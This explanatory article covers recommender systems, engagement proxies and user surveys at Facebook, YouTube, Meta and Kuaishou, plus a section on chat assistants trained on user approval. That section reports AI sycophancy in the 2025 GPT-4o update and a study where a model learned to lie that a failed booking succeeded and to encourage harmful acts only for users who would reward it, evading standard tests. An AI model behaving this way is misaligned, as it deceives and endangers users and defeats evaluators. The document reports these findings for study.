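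In August 2021, after surveys of users' views and criticism over the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts. Cunningham and colleagues quote a fuller description, in which the company said it had removed "all weight" from those predictions when deciding whether to promote such posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

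News publishers lost reach over the following years. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares posts by news outlets with almost 400,000 posts from 21 other pages, such as Walmart's and the NFL's, to separate the effects of Facebook's algorithm from general changes in how people used the site. If Ruth wanted news without the quarrels, removing the reward for quarrelling may have helped her, but she would have gained little if her feed then showed less news.

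### Engagement and quality

Many workshop participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to have lower quality scores, especially in politics and health. In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users rated the 1–2% of posts with the widest reach "bad" more often than average and "good" less often. This fits the theoretical warning that a proxy is least reliable among the highest-scoring items. Facebook had also found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They relied mainly on reposting material that had already drawn high engagement.

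Goodrow writes that YouTube has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. He points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than round-earth ones. This does not contradict Facebook's findings, because low-quality items could perform badly on average and still be common among the most successful ones.

Some kinds of engagement are better signs of quality than others. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments which appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those which appealed to one side. In 2022, Facebook tested a model that predicted whether viewers would dismiss a post, for instance by pressing the X in its corner. Using these predictions in ranking increased a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

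Facebook tested quality scores more directly by giving a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of these scores. The scores for clickbait and for "ad farms", a type of low-quality website, mattered most. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

### Why short tests mislead

In these experiments, the early results would have led a company to the wrong decision about long-term use, or to underestimate the effect:

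| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdback group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality terms | Posts seen up 0.4% after one month | Overall activity down after two years |
| Facebook tries near-chronological feeds | Time spent down 3% after ten days in 2018 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months in a separate 2020 test |

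One likely explanation is that people respond to individual posts immediately but take longer to change their habits. A user may click on a misleading headline today but decide that the app is a waste of time only after many such disappointments.

Suppose, using invented figures, that removing the quality terms makes each remaining user see 0.5% more posts but drives away 0.1% of users every month. Total views of posts would be up 0.4% after one month, as in Facebook's experiment. The gain would disappear after five months, and after two years the total would be down 1.9%. A two-week test would record the extra views but probably miss the departures, since only about one user in 2,000 would have left.

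An independent experiment also found that better content reduced platform use in the short term. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. Six weeks may be too short to tell whether they would eventually have come back more often.

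Long experiments are only a partial solution because companies have to withhold improvements from some users for months or years, and the product may have changed by the time the results arrive. The Facebook and YouTube examples are also based on measures of activity, so they show that better content can be good for business but are only indirect evidence that it is good for users. Cunningham and colleagues believe that many kinds of quality score increase retention, but platforms have more reason to publicise cases in which responsible choices were also profitable.

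### Evidence from the courts

Recent lawsuits have revealed more about how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, interprets its experiments. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, argued in court that Meta held an illegal monopoly. Facebook's head, Tom Alison, testified that users say in surveys that they want more posts from friends. According to The Verge's Lauren Feiner, he added that when people got more of these posts, they "visited Facebook less".

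Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta that November in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. By then, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% on Instagram viewing friends' content, according to SpaceDaily. Boasberg concluded that Meta was giving customers what they wanted, "unconnected videos picked just for them". He gave little weight to surveys of how people felt about the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* explains that the court found media coverage was the main influence on respondents' answers.

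In 2018, Zuckerberg promoted friends' posts over video, saying this was better for users. Seven years later, the company cited visits as evidence that users preferred the videos. Both claims could be true, since what draws people to an app may differ from what is good for them, and the court was deciding a competition case rather than what was good for users. The experiment also shows less than Alison's summary suggests. If a feed already shows posts from a user's closest friends, adding more friends' posts brings in what Boasberg called "marginal posts from marginal friends". Ruth might visit less because her former colleagues' posts bore her, and still care more about her sister's news than about any stranger's video.

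Outsiders cannot examine the experiments behind this conclusion. Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* notes that the paragraph describing them is almost entirely redacted, so readers cannot tell whether Meta measured anything besides how much people used its apps.

In August 2026, Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company aims to increase teenagers' "sessions", not their total time in the app, although he admitted that their time had been rising (Law360, *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). Sessions are probably a better measure than minutes, but the count can also rise because a session leaves a teenager wanting more and they return within the hour.

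The same trials have raised doubts about whether the internal records are complete. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta analyst argued that the company should keep its user research private because people had "misinterpreted and misrepresented" leaked findings. Leaks can mislead, since a memo may contain one employee's opinion, and leakers and journalists choose which memos the public sees. Publishing the full studies would address that problem better than withholding them.

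Companies also select evidence. In a federal trial in California, states revealed that Instagram's lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation before showing it to the chief executive, to reduce his legal risk. Law360's *'News To Me'* reports that he said he had not known about this. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that documents unsealed in October 2026 show Meta also rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health. If a company's records contain no finding of harm, that may be because the company did not allow anyone to look for it.

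## Incidents and tests in chat assistants trained on user approval

Developers of chat assistants also have to infer what users value from signs such as ratings and return visits. But an assistant writes its own answers, so it can produce whatever text Ruth in particular is most likely to approve of, while a feed can only show her posts that somebody has already written.

Suppose Ruth shows an assistant a letter to her council about road tax for cyclists, and the letter contains a factual mistake. Her response can affect later answers in two ways, the first of which is through training. If she presses thumbs-up, the company can add the exchange to a large collection of rated answers and train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to give all users high-scoring answers more often. *Reinforcement Learning from User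 Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of her next message and whether she returns the next day.

The other way is memory. The software stores short statements about Ruth, such as "opposes road tax for cyclists". *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that assistants increasingly insert such statements as text before the user's next question. The model stays the same, but its answers depend on her opinions as well as her question.

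Developers usually combine several reward signals, much as a ranking formula combines several predictions. Suppose an honest reply to Ruth's letter scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for predicted approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 1, the flattering reply gets a higher total score whenever the weight on approval is above 0.5. Researchers call the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily *sycophancy*.

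### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later acknowledged in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

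The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

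Before releasing the model, OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the model seemed to like it. This test could not have protected much against sycophancy, because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal.

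Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

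OpenAI then announced that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when user tests looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations. In its first account, it had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and offer more personalisation. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because he did not think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

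The episode shows that a model can pass its developer's tests and please its trial users while behaving in a way the developer finds unacceptable. It does not show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI released the changes together and published no results for versions that left one of them out. It also provides little evidence of how many people were harmed.

A later New York Times investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had optimised the chatbot to increase interaction, a motive that does not appear in OpenAI's two accounts of the April update. A list of cases cannot show how common such crises are, and some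 of these people might have had one without using ChatGPT.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with another assistant, Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because the assistant validated what the user already believed. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether training on user approval contributed.

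### Training on approval in experiments

Researchers had produced more extreme failures in simulations before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small model that already had safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users and retrained it on the users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

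In one setting, the user asks the assistant to book a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who wanted support for their impulses. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

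The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

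No real people took part in the experiment. Another language model supplied the ratings, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many users do.

Han and colleagues tested approval training on real users of Meta's AI chatbot, who can attach a heart to an answer. Only about 10 in 10,000 messages get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant with different weights on those predictions. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate weight increased the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher weight increased it by 28%, which would bring it to about 13 per 10,000 messages.

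The answers became more "positive and bubbly" but scored lower for helpfulness and safety. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the model repeatedly ended its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to imitate such endings.

### What approval measures

Approval still contains useful information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that answers with higher predicted approval were generally more helpful, but tended to be less safe. They also found that new users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of their first-day answers had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For someone with an even chance of staying, 8% higher odds would mean a chance of about 52% instead of 50%. The association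 may not be causal, since people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and come back more.

Human ratings also favour agreement less strongly than one might expect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of answers that people had compared. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Agreement was often appropriate, because the user was right.

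Cases in which the user is wrong are more worrying. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote for the answer they prefer. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a project that recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values. The researchers suggest that the difference depends partly on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. A company could therefore collect better ratings instead of abandoning them.

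Replacing users with an automated judge may not prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking criteria for desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for "supportiveness" rewarded answers to users that "validate their views". The researchers picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause trouble and trained versions of a small model to show each quality or its opposite. On average, the models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites.

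People also seem to like accurate assistants less than they might expect to. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain created four versions of one model by instructing it to be objective, to be mildly sycophantic, to be strongly sycophantic or to behave as usual. They first challenged its answers to factual questions repeatedly, and the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

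They then assigned 200 people to discuss policy with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback on emails from one. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly. Each study had about 50 people per version, so small differences could have gone undetected. The objective version's low ratings show that a company could make its assistant less accurate by choosing the version with the highest ratings, but they do not prove that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions were matters of opinion.

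### Memory and personal profiles

Training on ratings pushes a model towards what pleases users in general, and memory can help it adapt to what pleases a particular user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who made an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts by people who, in other Reddit users' judgement, had behaved badly. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not at least suggest that the person had done something wrong.

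| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

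For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts it contained. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after conversations that contained nothing about the user, so not every effect of context is personalisation.

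Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models, using 3,298 messages from invented people. Placing a person's profile directly before their message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the person and the message. Placing a long conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the message reduced the total increase to 2.4 points.

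Pulipaka and colleagues report a far higher figure, a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on 200 questions designed to reveal sycophancy caused by memory. But they had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the figure shows that such failures are easy to find, not how often they happen in ordinary use. Earlier tests would often have missed them because, as *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) explains, those tests mostly measure whether the software retrieves the right memory rather than whether it then uses that memory well.

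Memory can also make factual answers less accurate. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which small language models played students and larger ones taught them the answers to 100 questions. Students whose teachers had access to a user's chat history were 10.5% less accurate on average. The researchers then built a detector that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the history is distorting an answer. When the risk is high, the software removes or reduces the history's influence. This raised the average score on a mixture of factual and personal questions by more than 50%.

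Pulipaka and colleagues also included 100 questions that require memory, because an assistant that ignored every memory would avoid these errors but be much less useful. A vegetarian who asks for a recipe, for example, should not have to repeat that she doesn't eat meat. GPT-5.2 had the fewest harmful failures, but Claude Opus 4.5 made the best use of relevant memories.

The best evidence on how personalisation affects people over several days is more reassuring. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to assistants that remembered earlier sessions, used their answers to a personal survey or had no personal information. Each person talked to the assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. People felt closer to the assistant as the days passed, but personalisation did not increase this effect or make them accept more impossible suggestions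 in a later test.

After the first session, people were less inclined to follow the personalised assistants' advice, although the gap later narrowed. The assistant with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so the researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain the difference. In an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details people revealed also grew faster with that assistant. The study lasted only five days and used set topics, so it cannot rule out slower effects, including the gradual shifts in preference that worry recommender researchers.

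### What developers say they are optimising

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also said that it had changed how it used feedback, was improving its measures of long-term usefulness and had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

In published work, Meta researchers accept user approval as a training target, with safeguards. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are associated with retention, and recommend using predicted hearts in release decisions only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, also at Meta, advise against treating profiles as neutral context and suggest withholding them from some tasks that call for correction. These recommendations do not establish what Meta does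 in its products.

OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. As with a feed, this measure doesn't show why people return. Ruth might come back every day because the assistant finds the mistakes in her letters, or because it wrongly tells her there are none.

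## Surveys that ask users what they want to see

Many platforms also ask users directly, because return visits do not show why people came back. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with seven platforms, five of which were already using item-level surveys. These surveys ask people about a post or video they have just seen.

Surveys produce few answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that their short-video company, Kuaishou, attaches a questionnaire to only about 0.5% of video views, because questions interrupt people. Fewer than 2% of these questionnaires get a response, so 10,000 views produce at most one answer, which the platform has to use to work out how to rank everything else.

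### From a few answers to a score for every item

Platforms usually choose at random which post views to ask users about. A small minority of users produce most of the likes and comments, and organised groups can use buttons such as "report" to push down posts they oppose. Random surveys are harder for these groups to dominate because nobody can volunteer for them.

The timing of the question also affects whose opinions the platform collects. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. This ensures that people have seen enough to judge, but it leaves out those who disliked the video and swiped away sooner. At Meta, Bakhshi and colleagues also showed surveys after videos that users had skipped.

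Random sampling does not help if only enthusiasts answer. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok corrects for this. A model estimates the probability that a user will answer a survey, relying heavily on how many surveys she has answered before. TikTok then weights each answer by 1 divided by that probability.

Suppose TikTok asks 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones whether they liked a video. Of the keen users, 100 answer and 80 say yes. Of the reluctant users, 20 answer and 8 say yes. A simple count gives 88 likes in 120 answers, or 73%. Weighting adjusts for the different response rates by counting each keen user's answer as 10 people and each reluctant user's as 50, which gives 1,200 likes among 2,000 people, or 60%.

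In TikTok's tests, the correction made predictions more accurate for the users who were least likely to answer. But the researchers could check this only on people who did answer. If two users have identical data and the unhappier one always ignores surveys, weighting the answers can't reveal her opinion. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may tap an answer at random.

The platform next trains a model to predict how any user would answer about any item, much as it predicts likes. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) lists some of the inputs to such predictions, including the type of post, who posted it and how much engagement it has received. Kuaishou had few survey answers, and they would have had almost no influence on a model that also learned from billions of clicks. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers a small, separate set of parameters,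 and used the result to push the main model towards ranking satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

Finally, the company adds the predicted answer to the ranking formula as another term and chooses how much weight to give it. In the earlier example with Twitter's 2023 weights, the photograph of a restored bicycle scored 0.181 for Ruth and the road-tax post scored 0.740. Suppose a survey model gives a 60% chance that she would call the photograph worth her time and a 25% chance for the road-tax post. With a weight of 2 on this prediction, the photograph rises to 1.381 and the road-tax post to 1.240, so the photograph ranks first. With a weight of 1, the road-tax post would still rank first.

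### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, a system of this kind for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day, Meta randomly selects some viewing sessions and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for sampling and non-response, and converts each one to a yes or a no.

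A small model then estimates the probability of a yes. Its inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions of what the user will do, and new information about the user's behaviour and the video. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost in the final ranking, and those with low predicted interest move down. Meta also uses the predictions at an earlier stage, to find candidate videos.

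The table compares the model with the rules that Meta had previously used to guess people's interests.

| Measure | Earlier rules | UTIS model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos matched the user's interests. Out of 1,000 videos, the earlier rules would have identified about 369 as matches, 178 of them correctly. The new model would identify about 411, 260 of them correctly. Assuming that no video matched the user's interests would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules.

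Meta then ran an experiment with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content standards fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports that the system showed more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular.

The improvement in ratings was expected because the system was trained on ratings, but it was not guaranteed, since a model can fit old answers well and still choose videos that people dislike. Meta acknowledges that it still needs to serve people with short histories better, reduce bias in who receives the survey and make recommendations more varied.

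### Value, or a better form of engagement?

Ratings and engagement both rose in this experiment, so Meta did not have to choose between them. Meta also reports that every deployed use of the model improved the company's most important measures of retention, which makes the result harder to interpret. If a company tries many survey models and keeps the ones that bring people back, it will end up with models of what brings people back, regardless of how the survey questions are worded.

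Suppose one model raises the share of high ratings by 6% but reduces daily visits by 0.1%, while another raises the share of high ratings by 3% and daily visits by 0.1%. A company that won't accept lower retention will launch the second. Its users will be more satisfied than before, but less satisfied than they would have been with the first model.

Bakhshi and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction matters in practice. Their software used people's past behaviour to predict whether they would return the next day, and was right 78% of the time. Adding people's answers about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised accuracy to 83%. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" instead left it at 78%, and adding answers to the interest question raised it only to 78.2%, which was not a significant improvement. A company that chose its survey questions by this test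 would discard the two that come closer to asking about value.

The interest model still improved retention when Meta used it to rank videos. This may be because a single survey answer only weakly predicts whether a person will return, whereas a new ranking changes every video they see. The model also builds on predictions of engagement, so it may raise engagement partly by combining them better.

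A survey chosen for retention may also help users in other ways. For 14 days, Bakhshi and colleagues added predicted answers to a survey question about returning to the signals used for ranking. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large, but presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reported content fell by about 1.4%. The clearest effect was that people saw less content they objected to. The researchers caution that the test does not establish any long-run benefit to users.

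Kuaishou's seven-day experiment had a similar pattern. In one of the two settings it tested, satisfied answers rose by 0.93%, watch time by 0.56% and a seven-day measure of retention by 0.04%. Li and colleagues interpret this as "sustained user value", but a week is too short to show that. They also defend their survey by pointing out that users engage more with the videos they say they are satisfied with. This is some evidence that people answer sincerely, but platforms run surveys because engagement can mislead, and a survey that closely matched engagement would be redundant.

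A company shows what it is optimising when users' ratings and retention conflict. In 2020, Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted them. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that early tests reduced the visibility of objectionable posts but also reduced how often people opened the app. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

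Facebook acted on the survey, but retention limited how far it would go. A survey model that has to pass a retention test probably captures more of what people value than clicks do, but misses whatever they value that does not bring them back.

### How much an answer reveals

Models often predict survey answers poorly. One platform told the workshop that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. At that correlation, a post whose predicted answer is two standard deviations above average will get real answers that are, on average, 0.4 standard deviations above average. On a five-point scale with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, that post would get about 3.9.

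Some of this error is unavoidable, because the same person might rate the same video differently after a bad day at work. Small improvements can add up over billions of views, and some models do better. Meta's figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the UTIS model's yes-or-no predictions and people's converted answers, up from about 0.14 for the earlier rules, though results for yes-or-no answers are not strictly comparable with those for a full scale. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model may predict answers well for videos about cats but poorly for videos about politics.

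The answers depend on the wording. Workshop participants had often found that asking users whether a post angers them produces quite different answers from asking whether it would anger other people. Researchers have long asked about other people because respondents may be reluctant to admit something about themselves. But the two questions also differ in meaning, since a user may find a post about road tax funny and still expect it to infuriate others.

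People also rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so their answers do little to separate good videos from excellent ones. "Worth your time" is a low bar for a twenty-second video. YouTube counts viewing time as "valued" if the viewer gives the video four or five stars, and if nearly everyone does so, valued watch time is almost the same as watch time. YouTube has also tried a lopsided scale with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". A viewer who wants to be polite can choose "good", which is the second-lowest rating.

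### "Worth your time" and "good for the world"

Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019, according to Gupta's *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021). In a 15-day test in 2020, it used predicted answers to help rank political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Because Facebook had not asked anyone whether the posts were true, the result suggests that people tend to find false political posts less worthwhile than their clicks and comments imply. It does not show that users felt better served overall, or that the effect lasted.

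Platforms also cannot rely on such surveys to remove falsehoods from every feed. The predictions are specific to each user, so an accurate model should predict that a flat-earth enthusiast will consider a flat-earth video time well spent. YouTube therefore overrides predicted satisfaction in such cases, as described earlier.

The "good for the world" question asks users about a post's effect on everyone, not just on themselves. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to former Facebook employees, the company chose this question because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation. Checking a new question against other evidence is sensible, but a platform could also keep rewording a question until the answers support a policy it already favours, then announce that users had asked for the policy. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can use an innocuous question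 to justify a controversial intervention in this way. To judge such a justification, outsiders would need to know which other questions the platform tried.

### Why overall satisfaction rarely moves

Item-level surveys cannot detect a problem that builds up over an evening. User-level surveys cover the service as a whole, or people's lives, and work best when the question is narrow. Meta has regularly asked people whether they encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the previous seven days. In 2020, Instagram used such questions to find that recent changes had made reported bullying less severe, though no less common. Software that scans for abusive words might have missed this, because how much a message hurts depends on who sent it and what else is happening in the recipient's life.

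Broad measures such as satisfaction with the platform, well-being and political polarization rarely change enough for an experiment to detect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move the broadest of these measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of two points, that is less than a tenth of a point.

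A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group to detect an effect reliably:

**people per group ≈ 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²**

Detecting an effect of 0.05 requires 6,400 answers per group, and detecting an effect of 0.01 requires 160,000. If only 2% of people answer, as at Kuaishou, the company would have to survey eight million people per group to detect the smaller effect. Only the largest platforms can do this. Even at Facebook, one internal document called such measures "often too noisy" for everyday decisions.

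The effects are small partly because a feed is only one influence on someone's life. If Ruth has just lost her job, a better selection of bicycle videos will do little for her general well-being. For example, when Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% but general well-being did not change.

Averages can also hide larger effects. An average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. Diet videos may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. YouTube has tried to address this by reducing the amount of "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

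These experiments also miss any effect ranking has on what creators post. A null result, such as the one for well-being after Facebook's 2018 ranking change, therefore does not show that ranking has no effect on society.

### What young adults said they wanted

All these surveys cover items or experiences the platform has already supplied. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) instead asked young Americans what an ideal news feed would contain, and compared their answers with their behaviour.

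The researchers recruited people aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. To measure revealed preferences, they gave each participant one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. The posts included reliable news, fact-checking, science, a conspiracy theory, an untrustworthy news source and partisan posts from each side. To measure stated preferences, they showed each participant eight different posts of the same kinds and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

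The participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. One participant had already noticed, on a real platform, that liking a single conspiracy post brought many similar ones.

The final analysis included 20 of the 48 people who began the survey. Kim and colleagues left out four who showed no gap between the two kinds of preference, because they wanted to study how people explain the gap. The study therefore cannot show how common such gaps are. The test for a gap was also easy to meet. Anyone who engaged with a low-quality post counted as having a gap if they had given that kind of post no more than one coin. Ten coins spread over eight posts average only 1.25 each.

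The 20 participants then took part in an hour-long interview. Each chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. They then compared this feed with one that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook.

The participants' feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top, and they resembled the engagement-based feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their mix of political views was similar to that of the engagement-based feed. This is some evidence against the fear that people would ask only for opinions they share, although the researchers had supplied a balanced set of posts to choose from.

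Participants blamed the gap mainly on the platforms. They thought that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms earn money from those reactions, and that the most opinionated users react so often that the software gives them too much influence. The study did not test these theories, though they fit much of the evidence from Facebook.

When participants explained their own choices, they talked most about balance and accuracy. Eleven mentioned trustworthiness and only five mentioned entertainment. One hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up hostility between the parties. Another placed Fox News beside CNN so that the reader would not be "constantly bombarded with one kind of content". Neither post is balanced by itself, so a survey that asks about one post at a time would miss this preference, and a formula that scores each post separately cannot express it.

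Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a company would want to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which news sources were reliable. So even people who sincerely want accurate news, and have thought carefully about that preference, may not be able to pick it out.

### Are stated preferences idealised?

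People may describe the feed they think they ought to want. A student on a video call with a researcher may choose fact-checks and science, then go back to watching arguments. Participants got the coins for free and didn't have to use the feed they built. Designing it for somebody else may have made their choices even more high-minded, since people often recommend what is good for others more readily than they choose it for themselves.

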